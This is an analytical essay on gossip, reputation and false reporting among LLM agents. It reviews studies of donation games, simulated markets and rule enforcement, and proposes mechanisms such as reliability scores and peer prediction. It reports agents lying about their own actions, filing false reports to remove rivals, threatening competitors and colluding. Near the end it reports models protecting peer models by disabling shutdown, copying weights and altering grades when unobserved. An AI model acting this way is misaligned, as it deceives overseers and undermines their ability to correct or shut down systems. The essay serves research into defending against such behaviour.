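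Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism never gives players more than they could get from separate partnerships without gossip. Temporary ostracism can do better if players are patient enough or the community is large enough. When Ann is ostracized only temporarily, Bob looks forward to working with her again. Shirking on Carol would delay this, because Bob would then have to wait for forgiveness himself.

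ALIGN's recipients don't face this temptation, because they never meet the donor again. Many commercial agents will probably deal with each other repeatedly, and a customer that relies on a supplier may prefer not to report it. ALIGN's five-tone gossip also lets recipients make up reports. Ali and Miller left out this possibility to show that honesty is difficult even without it.

### Cooperation with and without gossip

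The next table gives the share of meetings in which donors helped, averaged over five runs. The last two columns come from versions in which recipients could send only a 0 or a 1.

| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | 0/1 ratings, agreed meaning | 0/1 ratings, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
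| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |

Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as reasoning models and the rest as chat models. DeepSeek-V3.1 is in both groups because they ran it with and without its thinking mode.

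Written gossip raised every model's cooperation, usually by a large amount. To test whether agents were responding to the incentive or would help regardless, Zhu and colleagues also ran conditions in which a self-interested agent should refuse to help. When they announced that the game would end after 36 rounds, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped and o4-mini helped 2% of the time, even with gossip. GPT-4o mini still helped in 96% of meetings and LLaMA 4 in 54%.

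They also lowered the discount factor.

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |

Helping is worthwhile at 0.5 and 0.99 but not at 0.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini follow this pattern closely. GPT-4o mini helps almost regardless of the incentive, so its 99% helping rate in the main experiment is weak evidence that reputations work.

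One of the explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner contains a correct calculation. At γ = 0.5 it valued helping at about 2 and refusing at about −0.333. The formula above gives (0.5 × 5 − 1) / (1 − 0.25) = 2 for helping. An agent that refused once, went on helping afterwards and never got help again would end up with −0.25 / 0.75 = −0.333. (It would do better to stop helping, for a total of 0, but that is still less than 2.)

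#### Small changes in the instructions

The results of less capable models changed a lot with details that shouldn't matter much. Without the explanation of equilibria, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 60% to 91%, while LLaMA 4 fell from 94% to 58%. Without the step in which agents reflect on their experience, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 fell to 0%, and Gemini rose to 98%. The two strongest reasoners stayed at 97% or more in both tests.

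Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip is the main cause of cooperation and that these additions are secondary. That seems right for the strongest models. For the others, the percentages in the main table probably depend a lot on the exact prompt.

#### Other games

Results also varied between games. Zhu and colleagues tried a two-sided version of the donation game, in which five agents play ten rounds and both partners decide at the same time whether to help. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner again reached 100%, but LLaMA 4 reached 17% and Gemini 23%.

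In a simulated market, six sellers chose between offering high- and low-quality goods, and buyers reviewed them publicly. Reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% among DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner agents, but only from 0% to 13% among GPT-4o mini agents. GPT-4o mini had almost always cooperated in the donation game, so a model's generosity in that game is a poor predictor of how it behaves as a seller.

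### Are words better than ratings?

The versions with 0/1 ratings are closest to image scoring. When Zhu and colleagues told all agents that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, four models cooperated 99% to 100% of the time and the other four 36% to 81%.

The four weaker models cooperated less with bare ratings than with written gossip, by 13 to 33 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat did slightly better with ratings. Zhu and colleagues conclude that bare ratings can't fully replace written gossip. But results varied so much between runs that none of the four drops is more than about 1.2 times its standard error, so each could easily be due to chance. The case for written gossip is fairly weak once agents agree on what a rating means.

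Agreement on what the ratings meant mattered much more than the choice between ratings and written gossip. Averaged over the eight models, cooperation was 86% with written gossip, 77% with agreed ratings and 43% with ratings whose meaning nobody had explained. The fall was steepest for o4-mini, from 99% to 20%. One o4-mini donor refused to give, reasoning that it would never meet the recipient again and that a signal without an established meaning could not bring it any future benefit.

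The recipient in that meeting, also running on o4-mini, then sent a 0 to warn others about the refusal. The agents already used the obvious code in their reports, but as donors they didn't assume others would understand it. Words avoid this problem because every agent can already interpret praise and criticism.

These experiments don't show whether agents judged by image scoring or standing. When nearly every agent helps, there are hardly any refusals that could be excused as justified. A rating of 0 also doesn't show whether a refusal was selfish or justified, although an agent could look up the recipient's earlier ratings. A written complaint could include the reason for a refusal, but the agent that was refused help writes it.

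### False gossip in the main experiment

Recipients sometimes sent false messages even though they had no reason to. One recipient using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. Another, using Qwen3, condemned a donor that had helped, said that reliable feedback was essential, and advised everyone to stop cooperating with that donor.

These false messages look more like mistakes than lies, since neither recipient could gain from them. Zhu and colleagues take the high cooperation despite such messages as a sign of robustness. But at b/c = 5, helping should remain worthwhile until about 40% of reports are reversed, if the errors fall evenly on everyone, so occasional false messages are a weak test of robustness.

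Most recipients seem to have been honest, and some gave reasons. One o4-mini agent wrote that sending a false 0 would undermine mutual cooperation and so lower its own long-term payoff. In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues describe, the recipient would lose nothing by lying. The agent either thought that one lie could change how everyone behaved or had another motive for honesty that it presented as self-interest.

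Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have learned human assumptions about reputation, politeness and broken norms from their training text. Models could have learned a habit of honest reporting the same way. This habit would resemble the preference for honesty that people show in experiments, and nobody knows how consistently models would keep to it when they could gain by lying.

### Donors who report on themselves

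Donors who refuse to give have an obvious reason to lie about it. In another version of the donation game, Zhu and colleagues let donors publish their own account of what they did, true or false, alongside the recipient's message. In the table, honesty is the share of rounds in which the donor's account was true.

| Model | Cooperation, recipient reports | Cooperation, donor also reports | Donor honesty |
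|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |

The falls for Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and LLaMA 4 are too large to confidently attribute to chance, even with only five runs. Qwen3 donors always refused to help, but in 64% of rounds they claimed to have helped. LLaMA 4 donors helped in 15% of rounds and told the truth in 15%. If the donors who helped were honest, nearly all of those who refused must have claimed to have helped.

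Lying still left these agents worse off. Their average discounted return fell from 14.5 to 2.2 for LLaMA 4 and from 10.7 to 0 for Qwen3.

#### Why cooperation collapsed

Recipients could still report every refusal, so it isn't obvious why the extra report should do so much damage. Suppose later donors can't tell whom to believe and pick one of the two reports at random. If recipients are honest, a donor who helped has two good reports, and one who refused and lied has one good and one bad. The rating gap is therefore 0.5, and helping brings in 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 for a cost of 1.

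Attentive donors could do better than picking at random. When recipients are honest, only a refusal leads to contradictory reports, so a contradiction means the donor refused. The self-reports removed little of the information needed for cooperation, and the collapse probably had more to do with how the agents reasoned.

One Qwen3 donor predicted that the recipient would contradict its false claim. It still refused to donate, because it reasoned that agents without a history faced no credible punishment in the first round. But the recipient's message would stay in the log for the rest of the game. Every Qwen3 donor in these runs refused, so even agents that reasoned more carefully would have had nobody to cooperate with.

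The option to lie may also have suggested to the agents that lying was acceptable. A version in which donors had to report truthfully would show whether cooperation fell because of the lies or because the instructions had changed.

#### Does better reasoning protect cooperation?

Zhu and colleagues say that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models when donors can lie. Seven of the eight models cooperated more than they did without gossip, but three of the eight lost most of the cooperation they had shown when only recipients gossiped.

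They attribute the difference to reasoning ability, and the results of DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini fit this explanation. But they class Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 as reasoning models in the main experiment, then treat them as examples of weaker reasoning here. GPT-4o mini, a chat model, did better than both.

DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner comparison because the same model ran in two modes. When donors could lie, it cooperated 100% of the time with thinking and 73% without. The second figure has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the data are consistent with thinking having a large benefit or hardly any.

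### A free rider and a colluding pair

Zhu and colleagues also placed hostile agents in the population. The first was a free rider that always refused to donate and never sent a message. Other agents helped it less and less as it met more of them. No agent met it twice, so they must have learned about it from the log.

A silent free rider is easy to punish because it doesn't file bad reports on donors who refuse it, so nobody has to work out whether those refusals were justified.

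In the second, harder test, two colluders always refused to donate and spread false praise of each other and false criticism of everyone else. With most models, regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. In their slides on the study, Zhu and colleagues call this effective ostracism and say that capable models filtered out the false messages.

The strength of the attack depends on how often the colluders could submit reports. If the experiment kept to nine agents and the usual rules, the colluders met each other only once, and only the recipient in that meeting could praise the other. In their seven other turns as recipient, they could slander seven of the regular agents' 28 acts. So 25% of reports about regular agents would be false, and one of the colluders' eight refusals would earn praise. These false reports would lower the rating gap to 1 − 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.625.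 A good deed would then be worth about 3.1 for a cost of 1, so cooperation should survive.

Comparing average payoffs is also a lenient way to measure ostracism. Suppose regular agents always help each other and help colluders in a share f of their meetings. Under the same assumptions and without discounting, a regular agent earns 12 − f and a colluder earns 17.5f. Colluders earn more only if f is above about 65%, so regular agents could help colluders in most meetings and still earn more than they do. The average could also hide a case where other agents mostly stopped helping a regular agent because of slander.

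Both colluders exposed themselves by refusing to donate to anyone. Zhu and colleagues did not test an agent that always helps and lies only about selected rivals. In a summary for general readers, they call for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

### Identical agents and a complete log

All nine agents in the main experiments ran on the same model with the same instructions, so the readers of each message would probably have judged the act as its author did. Agents from different companies would lack this advantage. The models also ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers.

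When Tewolde and colleagues mixed six newer models, the models cooperated far less, even though they saw true records instead of gossip. The games and instructions also differed, so the mixture may not be the reason. Still, the result is a reason not to expect 98% or 100% cooperation from a mixed population.

The games were also short. Each agent was the donor only four times, which left little time for agents to discover a profitable lie or for slander to push a helpful agent into refusing. Agents could revise their plans during a run, but strategies did not spread to new generations, unlike in the simulations where honesty drifted away. Five runs per condition are enough to detect a drop from 94% to 15%, but not most of the smaller differences.

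All of the models date from 2024 or 2025. Later models may well reason more like DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, which would make them better at identifying when cooperation benefits them. It would also make them better at identifying when a false report benefits them, but ALIGN's recipients had no opportunity to gain from one.

Every agent could read every message, which kept disagreement about reputations low. Zhu and colleagues accept that the full log would not fit into a prompt in a large population, and they suggest that agents retrieve only the messages about their current partner. That would be enough for image scoring, but standing also requires the messages about anyone the partner refused to help.

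## False reports among competing LLM agents

In the donation game, an agent loses nothing when another agent has a good reputation, but it does lose when the two are competing. Suppose 16 equally popular marketing agents share the votes of 64 users, so that each gets 4 votes. If one agent disappears, the others get about 4.3 each. An agent that can remove a rival by reporting it therefore gains whether or not the report is true.

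Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what LLM agents do with this power in three simulated settings.

- On social media, each agent advertises a product with one post per round. Each of 64 simulated users can vote for one post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes.
- In a chatbot market, agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner earns 1 point.
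- In a fishery, agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each may catch up to 100 per round, and the remaining fish reproduce. If fewer than 100 are left, fishing ends for everyone.

Each setting has rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent can report another for breaking them. Reporting costs nothing. Agents learn who has left the game but not who reported whom, so a false accuser has little reason to fear retaliation. In the simplest version, one report removes its target for the rest of the 15 rounds.

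Half of the agents were "good" and half "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad ones by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The 20,000 examples contained bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, fishing or reporting. The good agents in these runs got examples of good advice and secure code. In other runs, the bad agents differed from the good ones only in their prompts. Ye and Steinhardt told them to win at all costs in the mildest prompt, hinted in another that they could use enforcement to eliminate competitors, and told them in the harshest to use false reports to do so. All of these agents ran on the same model, Qwen3-Next.

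### Who filed false reports

GPT-5 mini judged whether each agent had broken the rules. Ye and Steinhardt counted a report as false if GPT-5 mini had not flagged the reported agent.

| Setting | Fine-tuned bad agents | Bad agents told only to win |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | mostly false reports | somewhat more false reports than good agents |
| Chatbots | mostly false reports | somewhat more false reports than good agents |
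| Fishery | mostly accurate reports | far more false reports than fine-tuned agents |

The count of false reports includes honest mistakes. It also includes some accurate reports, because the judge missed 20% to 24% of the rule-breakers that a stronger model identified. But the same judge assessed the reports of good and bad agents, so its mistakes probably don't explain why the two groups differed so much.

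On social media and in the chatbot market, the simplest system removed good agents nearly as fast as fine-tuned bad ones. It worked better in the fishery, where it removed the bad agents faster. But when the bad agents were told to win by any means, false reports eliminated most of the fishers within three rounds.

Some fine-tuned agents stated their motives. One wrote in its reasoning that it would report another agent because their products competed directly. A few sent private messages that threatened rivals or asked other agents to report those rivals. Agents may have such a motive without writing it down, so these cases show only the minimum amount of deliberate abuse.

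As fine-tuning increased from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, bad agents filed more false reports and good agents filed more accurate ones. The pattern also appeared with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B.

The number of competitors made little difference to the rate of false reports. By the arithmetic above, removing one of 16 equal rivals on social media gains each survivor 0.27 votes per round, while removing one of 64 gains only 0.016. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that abuse may be worthwhile whenever it is possible, or that the models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to the level of competition. Since an agent loses nothing by reporting, even the smaller gain gives a selfish agent a reason to do it.

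### Why fishers were more honest

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference between settings to what the agents compete for. On social media, a rival that follows the rules can take as many votes as one that breaks them, so a false report is as useful as an accurate one. In the fishery, agents that catch too much deplete the stock for everyone, so even a selfish agent benefits from getting rid of them.

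The lake can replace at most 225 fish per round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. Removing an agent that takes the maximum of 100 therefore saves about nine times as many fish as removing one that keeps to its share.

But removing a restrained fisher also leaves more fish for the others. Two agents could each catch 100 fish in every round without emptying the lake, so a purely selfish agent should report everyone except one partner. The fine-tuned agents didn't do this, so payoffs can explain why they preferred to report overfishers but not why they didn't report restrained fishers.

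Violations may also have been easier to find in the fishery, because every agent could see what the others had caught. In a sample of transcripts, the judge flagged 55% of fishers but only 31% of social media marketers, so even random accusations would have been right more often in the fishery. This can't be the whole explanation either, since the judge flagged 56% of chatbots and the reports there were still mostly false.

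The chatbot result is harder to explain by self-interest. An agent faces one opponent per round however many agents remain, so removing a rival raises its chance of winning only if that rival is stronger than average. The instructions may have encouraged agents to connect reporting with winning. To get them to report more, Ye and Steinhardt asked them in a single sentence to think about improving their leaderboard position and about whether their last opponent deserved a report. The good agents received the same sentence and filed a smaller share of false reports, so the wording alone didn't cause the abuse.

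### Giving reporters a score

One improvement is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small language model read the accused agent's last three rounds of activity and the reporter's stated reason, and remove the agent only if it had clearly broken a rule. A liar can still try again every round without penalty, and each attempt requires another check.

The researchers then tried removing any reporter whose report the checker rejected. This deters lying, but it punishes one honest mistake as harshly as repeated slander.

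Their next method gives each reporter a reliability score. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent has no record, so its score starts at 2/3. When it reports a rival, its score is added to the rival's suspicion level. The checker steps in once that level reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. After the check, the record of every agent that reported the rival is updated, and the rival's suspicion level returns to zero.

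An agent can offset false reports with accurate ones. If a share p of its reports is false, its score settles at 1 − p, so it can lie in up to a third of its reports and still have the standing of a newcomer.

To prevent this, Ye and Steinhardt made false reports count for more than accurate ones. Counting each as three still leaves a stable level for a mixed strategy. An agent that lies half the time, for example, settles at 0.25 and loses nothing more by continuing. So they also made the penalty grow, with the first false report counting as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on. The score becomes

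(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)).

The table follows a reporter that files one report per round, repeating a pattern of two accurate reports and then a false one. It assumes that the checker examines every report and makes no mistakes.

| Round | Report | Equal weights | False reports count triple | Growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | accurate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
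| 2 | accurate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | false | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | accurate | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | accurate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | false | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 7 | accurate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 8 | accurate | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 9 | false | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The reporter's score returns to its starting value after every lie with equal weights, eventually settles at 0.40 with triple weights, and falls towards zero with the growing penalty.

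A patient liar would first build up a good record and then start filing false reports. Out of 300 reports, it could file 100 false ones under equal weights without its score dropping below 2/3, compared with 42 under triple weights and only 9 under the growing penalty.

#### The effect on honest reporters

The growing penalty doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes. A new agent whose first report is rejected falls from 0.67 to 0.33 and needs six confirmed reports to recover. After a second rejection, it needs 18 in total.

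Over time, even a conscientious reporter loses influence. Suppose the checker rejects one in ten of its reports because either the reporter or the checker sometimes errs. Its score is back to 0.67 after 20 reports and down to 0.36 after 100. This decline matters little in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would probably have to stop counting old mistakes.

### How well the scores worked

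Ye and Steinhardt compared the share of rule-breakers that each method removed (the true-positive rate) with the share of rule-abiding agents it removed by mistake (the false-positive rate). They summarized the trade-off in a number that is 1 for random removal and higher for better methods. The next table gives this number for fine-tuned agents and for agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system.

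| Method | Social, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishery, fine-tuned | Social, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Also remove rejected reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Score, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
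| Score, growing penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

The score with a growing penalty ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tested. At the same true-positive rate, their best method had about half the false-positive rate of the simplest system. In 8 of the 12 combinations, the growing penalty also required less checking than examining every report, because reports from unreliable agents often didn't trigger a check.

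Removing rejected reporters worked best against agents that lied constantly, since they could be identified from their own reports. Against fine-tuned chatbots, it did worse than chance. On social media, where bad agents were told only to win, its final true-positive rate was about the same as the growing penalty's, but its false-positive rate was roughly twice as high. A platform that doesn't know what kind of liar to expect is safer with the growing penalty.

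The figures in the table average eight runs per case. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated some cases with four runs each, the growing penalty scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 against fine-tuned agents on social media, so differences of that size between methods could be due to chance.

### Why some reports must be checked

The reliability score can reduce the number of checks but can't replace them, because without a checker nobody could tell which reports to count in v and which in f. In these settings, the posts, answers and catches were public, so the checker could read them. In a donation game where only the recipient sees what the donor did, the checker would have no such evidence, and the score would work only if the platform could verify at least some of the acts, for example from a payment log.

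A reporter might also fool the checker with a persuasive lie, because the checker is a small model that reads the reporter's explanation along with the evidence. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they didn't test attacks on the checker.

A market can also rely on buyers to start checks. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers and buyers using GPT-4o. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings. The buyers had no obvious reason to rate falsely, but sellers still misrepresented their goods when ratings were the only safeguard.

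Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. A buyer could pay a fixed fee to challenge the claim and received the deposit if the claim was false. Suppose a seller saves 2 by passing off poor goods as good ones, and the deposit is 5. Lying about a warranted product is then profitable only if buyers challenge fewer than 40% of false claims. Buyers have a reason to challenge as long as the deposit exceeds the fee. Warrants also require that someone can verify the true quality after the sale.

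### A memory of broken announcements

Agents could also track who has told the truth and decide for themselves how to respond. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game with twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini. The agents built up industry and military strength, which used up a common stock of natural resources, and they could attack their neighbours and seize their industry. If the stock ran out, everyone lost. The instructions falsely stated that the agents could restore the stock.

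Before each turn, agents could announce whom they would attack next, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these announcements with what the agents then did. They found that 44% were false when the instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% when the instructions allowed it.

In most false announcements, an agent threatened an attack and then either didn't carry it out or attacked a different target from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of cases.

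Not every false announcement was a lie, because agents announced their plans a turn ahead and saw their neighbours' new strength before acting. A threatened neighbour might arm itself, giving the attacker good reason to change its plan. The 44% figure is therefore best read as a measure of unreliable announcements.

In some runs, agents could also see how often each neighbour's announcements had been true. This hardly changed the overall rate of false announcements, but it made broken promises of peace even rarer. The stock ran out in none of the runs with this record, compared with 13% of runs without it. When the instructions didn't mention lying, agents preserved 54% of the stock with the record and 40% without it.

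The record may have had little effect on lying because it carried no automatic penalty. In Ye and Steinhardt's system, a false report reduces the weight of the agent's next one. Here the neighbours had to decide whether to respond to a lie, and an empty threat gave them little to punish. The agents were also announcing their own plans rather than rating each other, and the simulation itself checked those announcements against what they did. If an agent had to rely on its neighbours' accounts of who had lied, those accounts could also be false.

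### Ratings learned for the rater's own benefit

The agents in these studies came with habits from their training, but the learner that Lin and colleagues trained on its own payoff started with none. Their method, the "reciprocity gradient", first models the other agents from their public behaviour. It then calculates how slightly raising or lowering the learner's ratings would affect what those agents do later, and adjusts the ratings in the direction that increases the learner's payoff.

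What it learned depended on the other agents and on how often it met them.

| The other agents | Ratings the learner gave |
|---|---|
| Donate more to recipients with better reputations, and rate honestly | top marks for everyone |
| Follow simple standing or stern judging | close to the amount the donor gave |
| One helps more when its own reputation is good, one never helps | high for generous donors, low for others |
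| One helps more when its own and the recipient's reputations are good, one never helps | high for generous donors, low for others |
| The same two, but each agent donates to each other agent only once | the same rating for everyone |

In the first three rows, Lin and colleagues fixed the learner's donations and trained only its ratings. In the last two they trained both.

In the first row, the learner inflated its ratings because this benefited it. It donated according to the recipient's reputation, so rating others higher presumably made it more generous to them and earned it better ratings in return.

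In the third row, the learner earned about 2.1 per meeting with informative ratings, compared with about 0.4 for giving everyone top marks. It needed to praise the cooperative agent, which stopped helping when its reputation fell. It also benefited from giving the defector a low rating, because its fixed rule then made it stop donating to that agent.

The last row comes closest to indirect reciprocity. In all seven runs, the learner ended up giving every donor the same rating, which made the ratings useless, and its payoff fell from 98% to 80% of what full cooperation would bring. Lin and colleagues found that the training signal for ratings was five times weaker than when agents met repeatedly. Because the learner did not meet the same agent again, a rating had little influence on what it later received.

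The learner's near-perfect results with informative ratings thus relied partly on direct reciprocity and are weak evidence that self-interest would lead strangers to rate honestly. The learner didn't slander anyone who had been generous, but none of the other agents was a rival whose losses would have benefited it.

### Models that protect other models

Competing agents have a reason to rate each other too harshly, but some recent evidence suggests that models instead give false praise, even when they gain nothing from it.

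*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) examined whether models protect another model without being asked. All the models tested did so in some form, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They deliberately put errors in their answers, disabled shutdown procedures or copied the other model's weights elsewhere. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, lists inflated scores among the ways models protect each other.

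According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models assigned to grade a peer pretended to grade accurately when they thought humans were watching, then altered the scores when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts never mentioned protecting a peer. The models learned about their relationship with it from documents in the test environment.

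Here the grader apparently knew the correct score, unlike in the leniency described earlier, where a model marks another's wrong answer as right because it has made the same mistake. If the misreporting depends on whether a model thinks it is being watched, an announced audit will make its ratings look more honest than they usually are.

The tests concerned models that faced shutdown, so they don't show how often a model would inflate an ordinary rating. But in a system like Ye and Steinhardt's, a confirmed report does remove an agent, and the checker is a language model. If the checker protected the accused agent, it would also harm the honest reporter, because the system would record the accurate report as false.

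## Making honest rating pay when ratings cannot be checked

Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores depend on a checker that can look at the evidence. When only the raters saw the act, a platform has to rely on the ratings themselves, complaints, or whatever records the transaction leaves.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Two people rate the same thing, and the platform pays each according to how well their report predicts the other's. Raters report only what they saw, and the platform turns each report into a prediction. To do this, it must know roughly how common good and bad events are and how often raters make mistakes.

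Suppose Ana and Cleo both watch Ben decide whether to help a recipient. In this population 98% of donors help, and each witness misreads 5% of acts. Ana thinks she sees Ben refuse. Refusals are so rare that she has probably misread the act, and by Bayes' rule there is a 70% chance that Cleo saw Ben help. If the platform paid witnesses just for agreeing, Ana would do better to report that he helped.

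Peer prediction removes this temptation. If Ana reports a refusal, the platform predicts a 70% chance that Cleo reports help. If Ana reports help, the platform predicts 95%. It then gives Ana the natural logarithm of the probability it had assigned to Cleo's actual report, plus 3 points to keep the reward positive.

| Ana's report | Payment if Cleo reports help | Payment if Cleo reports a refusal |
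|---|---|---|
| Help | 2.95 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | 2.64 | 1.80 |

After seeing a refusal, Ana can expect

- 0.70 × 2.64 + 0.30 × 1.80 = 2.39 if she reports it
- 0.70 × 2.95 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 2.07 if she reports help.

After seeing help, Ana can expect 2.80 for reporting it and 2.60 for reporting a refusal. Ana does best by being honest if Cleo is honest, and the same holds for Cleo, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium. The logarithm ensures this because the average payment is highest when the platform's prediction matches Ana's own belief, and only an honest report produces that prediction. Miller and colleagues prove the result for any number of possible ratings, as long as different observations lead to different beliefs about the other rater.

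Ana may also gain from lying. Slandering Ben after seeing him help lowers her expected payment by 0.20. If the slander is worth 1 point to her, the platform has to multiply all payments by about 5 to keep her honest. Miller and colleagues show that scaling can outweigh any outside gain up to a limit that the platform chooses, but the platform has to guess how much a lie is worth.

### Acts and verdicts

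Under image scoring, honest reports bring the rating gap back to 0.90, the level that honest mistakes allow. Standing is harder because the witness must also judge the recipient. For example, under stern judging with private opinions, agents end up disagreeing about half of all players. Ana and Cleo may both see Ben refuse and reach unrelated verdicts about him, so Ana's verdict does not help predict Cleo's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI-assisted research in economic theory, reports a failure of this kind. One attempt to elicit honest grades scored each grader against a number independent of what the grader had observed. Under such a score, a constant report does at least as well as an honest one.

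A platform can avoid the problem by asking witnesses only what the donor did and calculating everyone's standing itself. Peer prediction can then restore the gap under both rules.

The method still needs a second witness, and in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, only the recipient saw what the donor did. A platform could compare the recipient's report with the next recipient's report on the same donor. But Miller and colleagues warn that sellers who vary their quality strategically could break the link between successive ratings, and discriminators could cause the same problem because they are designed to treat recipients differently.

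### Why uniform praise can also be an equilibrium

Suppose Cleo reports help whatever she sees. Ana then gets 2.95 for reporting help and 2.64 for reporting a refusal, so she does best to always report help too. This is an equilibrium that pays both raters more than honesty, which earns 2.77 on average, but it makes the ratings useless. Always reporting a refusal is also an equilibrium, but it pays only 1.80. The platform can take each rater's payment from another rater's account, so that raters can't all gain at once. This removes the bonus for everyone always reporting help, but a rater who expects the others to do so still does best to report help too.

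*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) solves this by using several events. In the simplest version of the scheme, a rater earns 1 point for agreeing with another rater about the same event and loses 1 point if their reports on two different events agree. If both raters praise everyone, their reports agree in both cases, so each rater gains 1 point, loses 1 point and ends with 0.

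Honest witnesses in the example agree about the same act 90.5% of the time and about different acts 87.3% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.032, per report. The amount is small because nearly all donors help, so witnesses mostly agree even about different acts. If 80% of donors helped, honest witnesses would earn 0.26 per report. The more a population cooperates, the more the platform has to scale up the payments.

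Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is the equilibrium with the highest payoff, even when raters differ in ability. Raters get the same payoff in one other case, when they all swap "good" and "bad". *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) finds the same ambiguity in a related reward for language models. Honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each event has any chance, however small, of including a reliably honest rater, even if the platform doesn't know who that rater is.

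### How collusion breaks the scheme

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know who else is rating the same event. But raters who agree on a cue in advance can collude without knowing this. Suppose all raters call a donor good if its name starts with a letter in the first half of the alphabet and bad otherwise. They always agree about the same donor and agree about two different donors half the time, so each report earns 0.5, about 16 times as much as an honest one. Copies of one model might do something similar without planning to, because names and wording can shift their verdicts in the same direction.

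A smaller group can target a single rival. Suppose Ana sees Ben help but knows that some raters always call him bad. In the scheme with several events, she earns more by calling him bad as soon as another rater is more likely to call Ben bad than to call a typical donor bad. Honest mistakes lead raters to call 6.8% of donors bad overall, and 5.1% of those whom Ana has seen helping. If 2% of the other raters always call Ben bad, the chance that another rater does so rises above 6.8%, and Ana earns more by joining them. In the original scheme, it takes about 10%. Bad ratings are rare in a cooperative population, so the scheme pays well for matching one.

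Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and asking an outside expert to investigate them. Random matching makes it hard for two colluders to count on being matched with each other. It does much less against a large group, whose members will often be matched by chance, and the outside expert needs evidence that may not exist.

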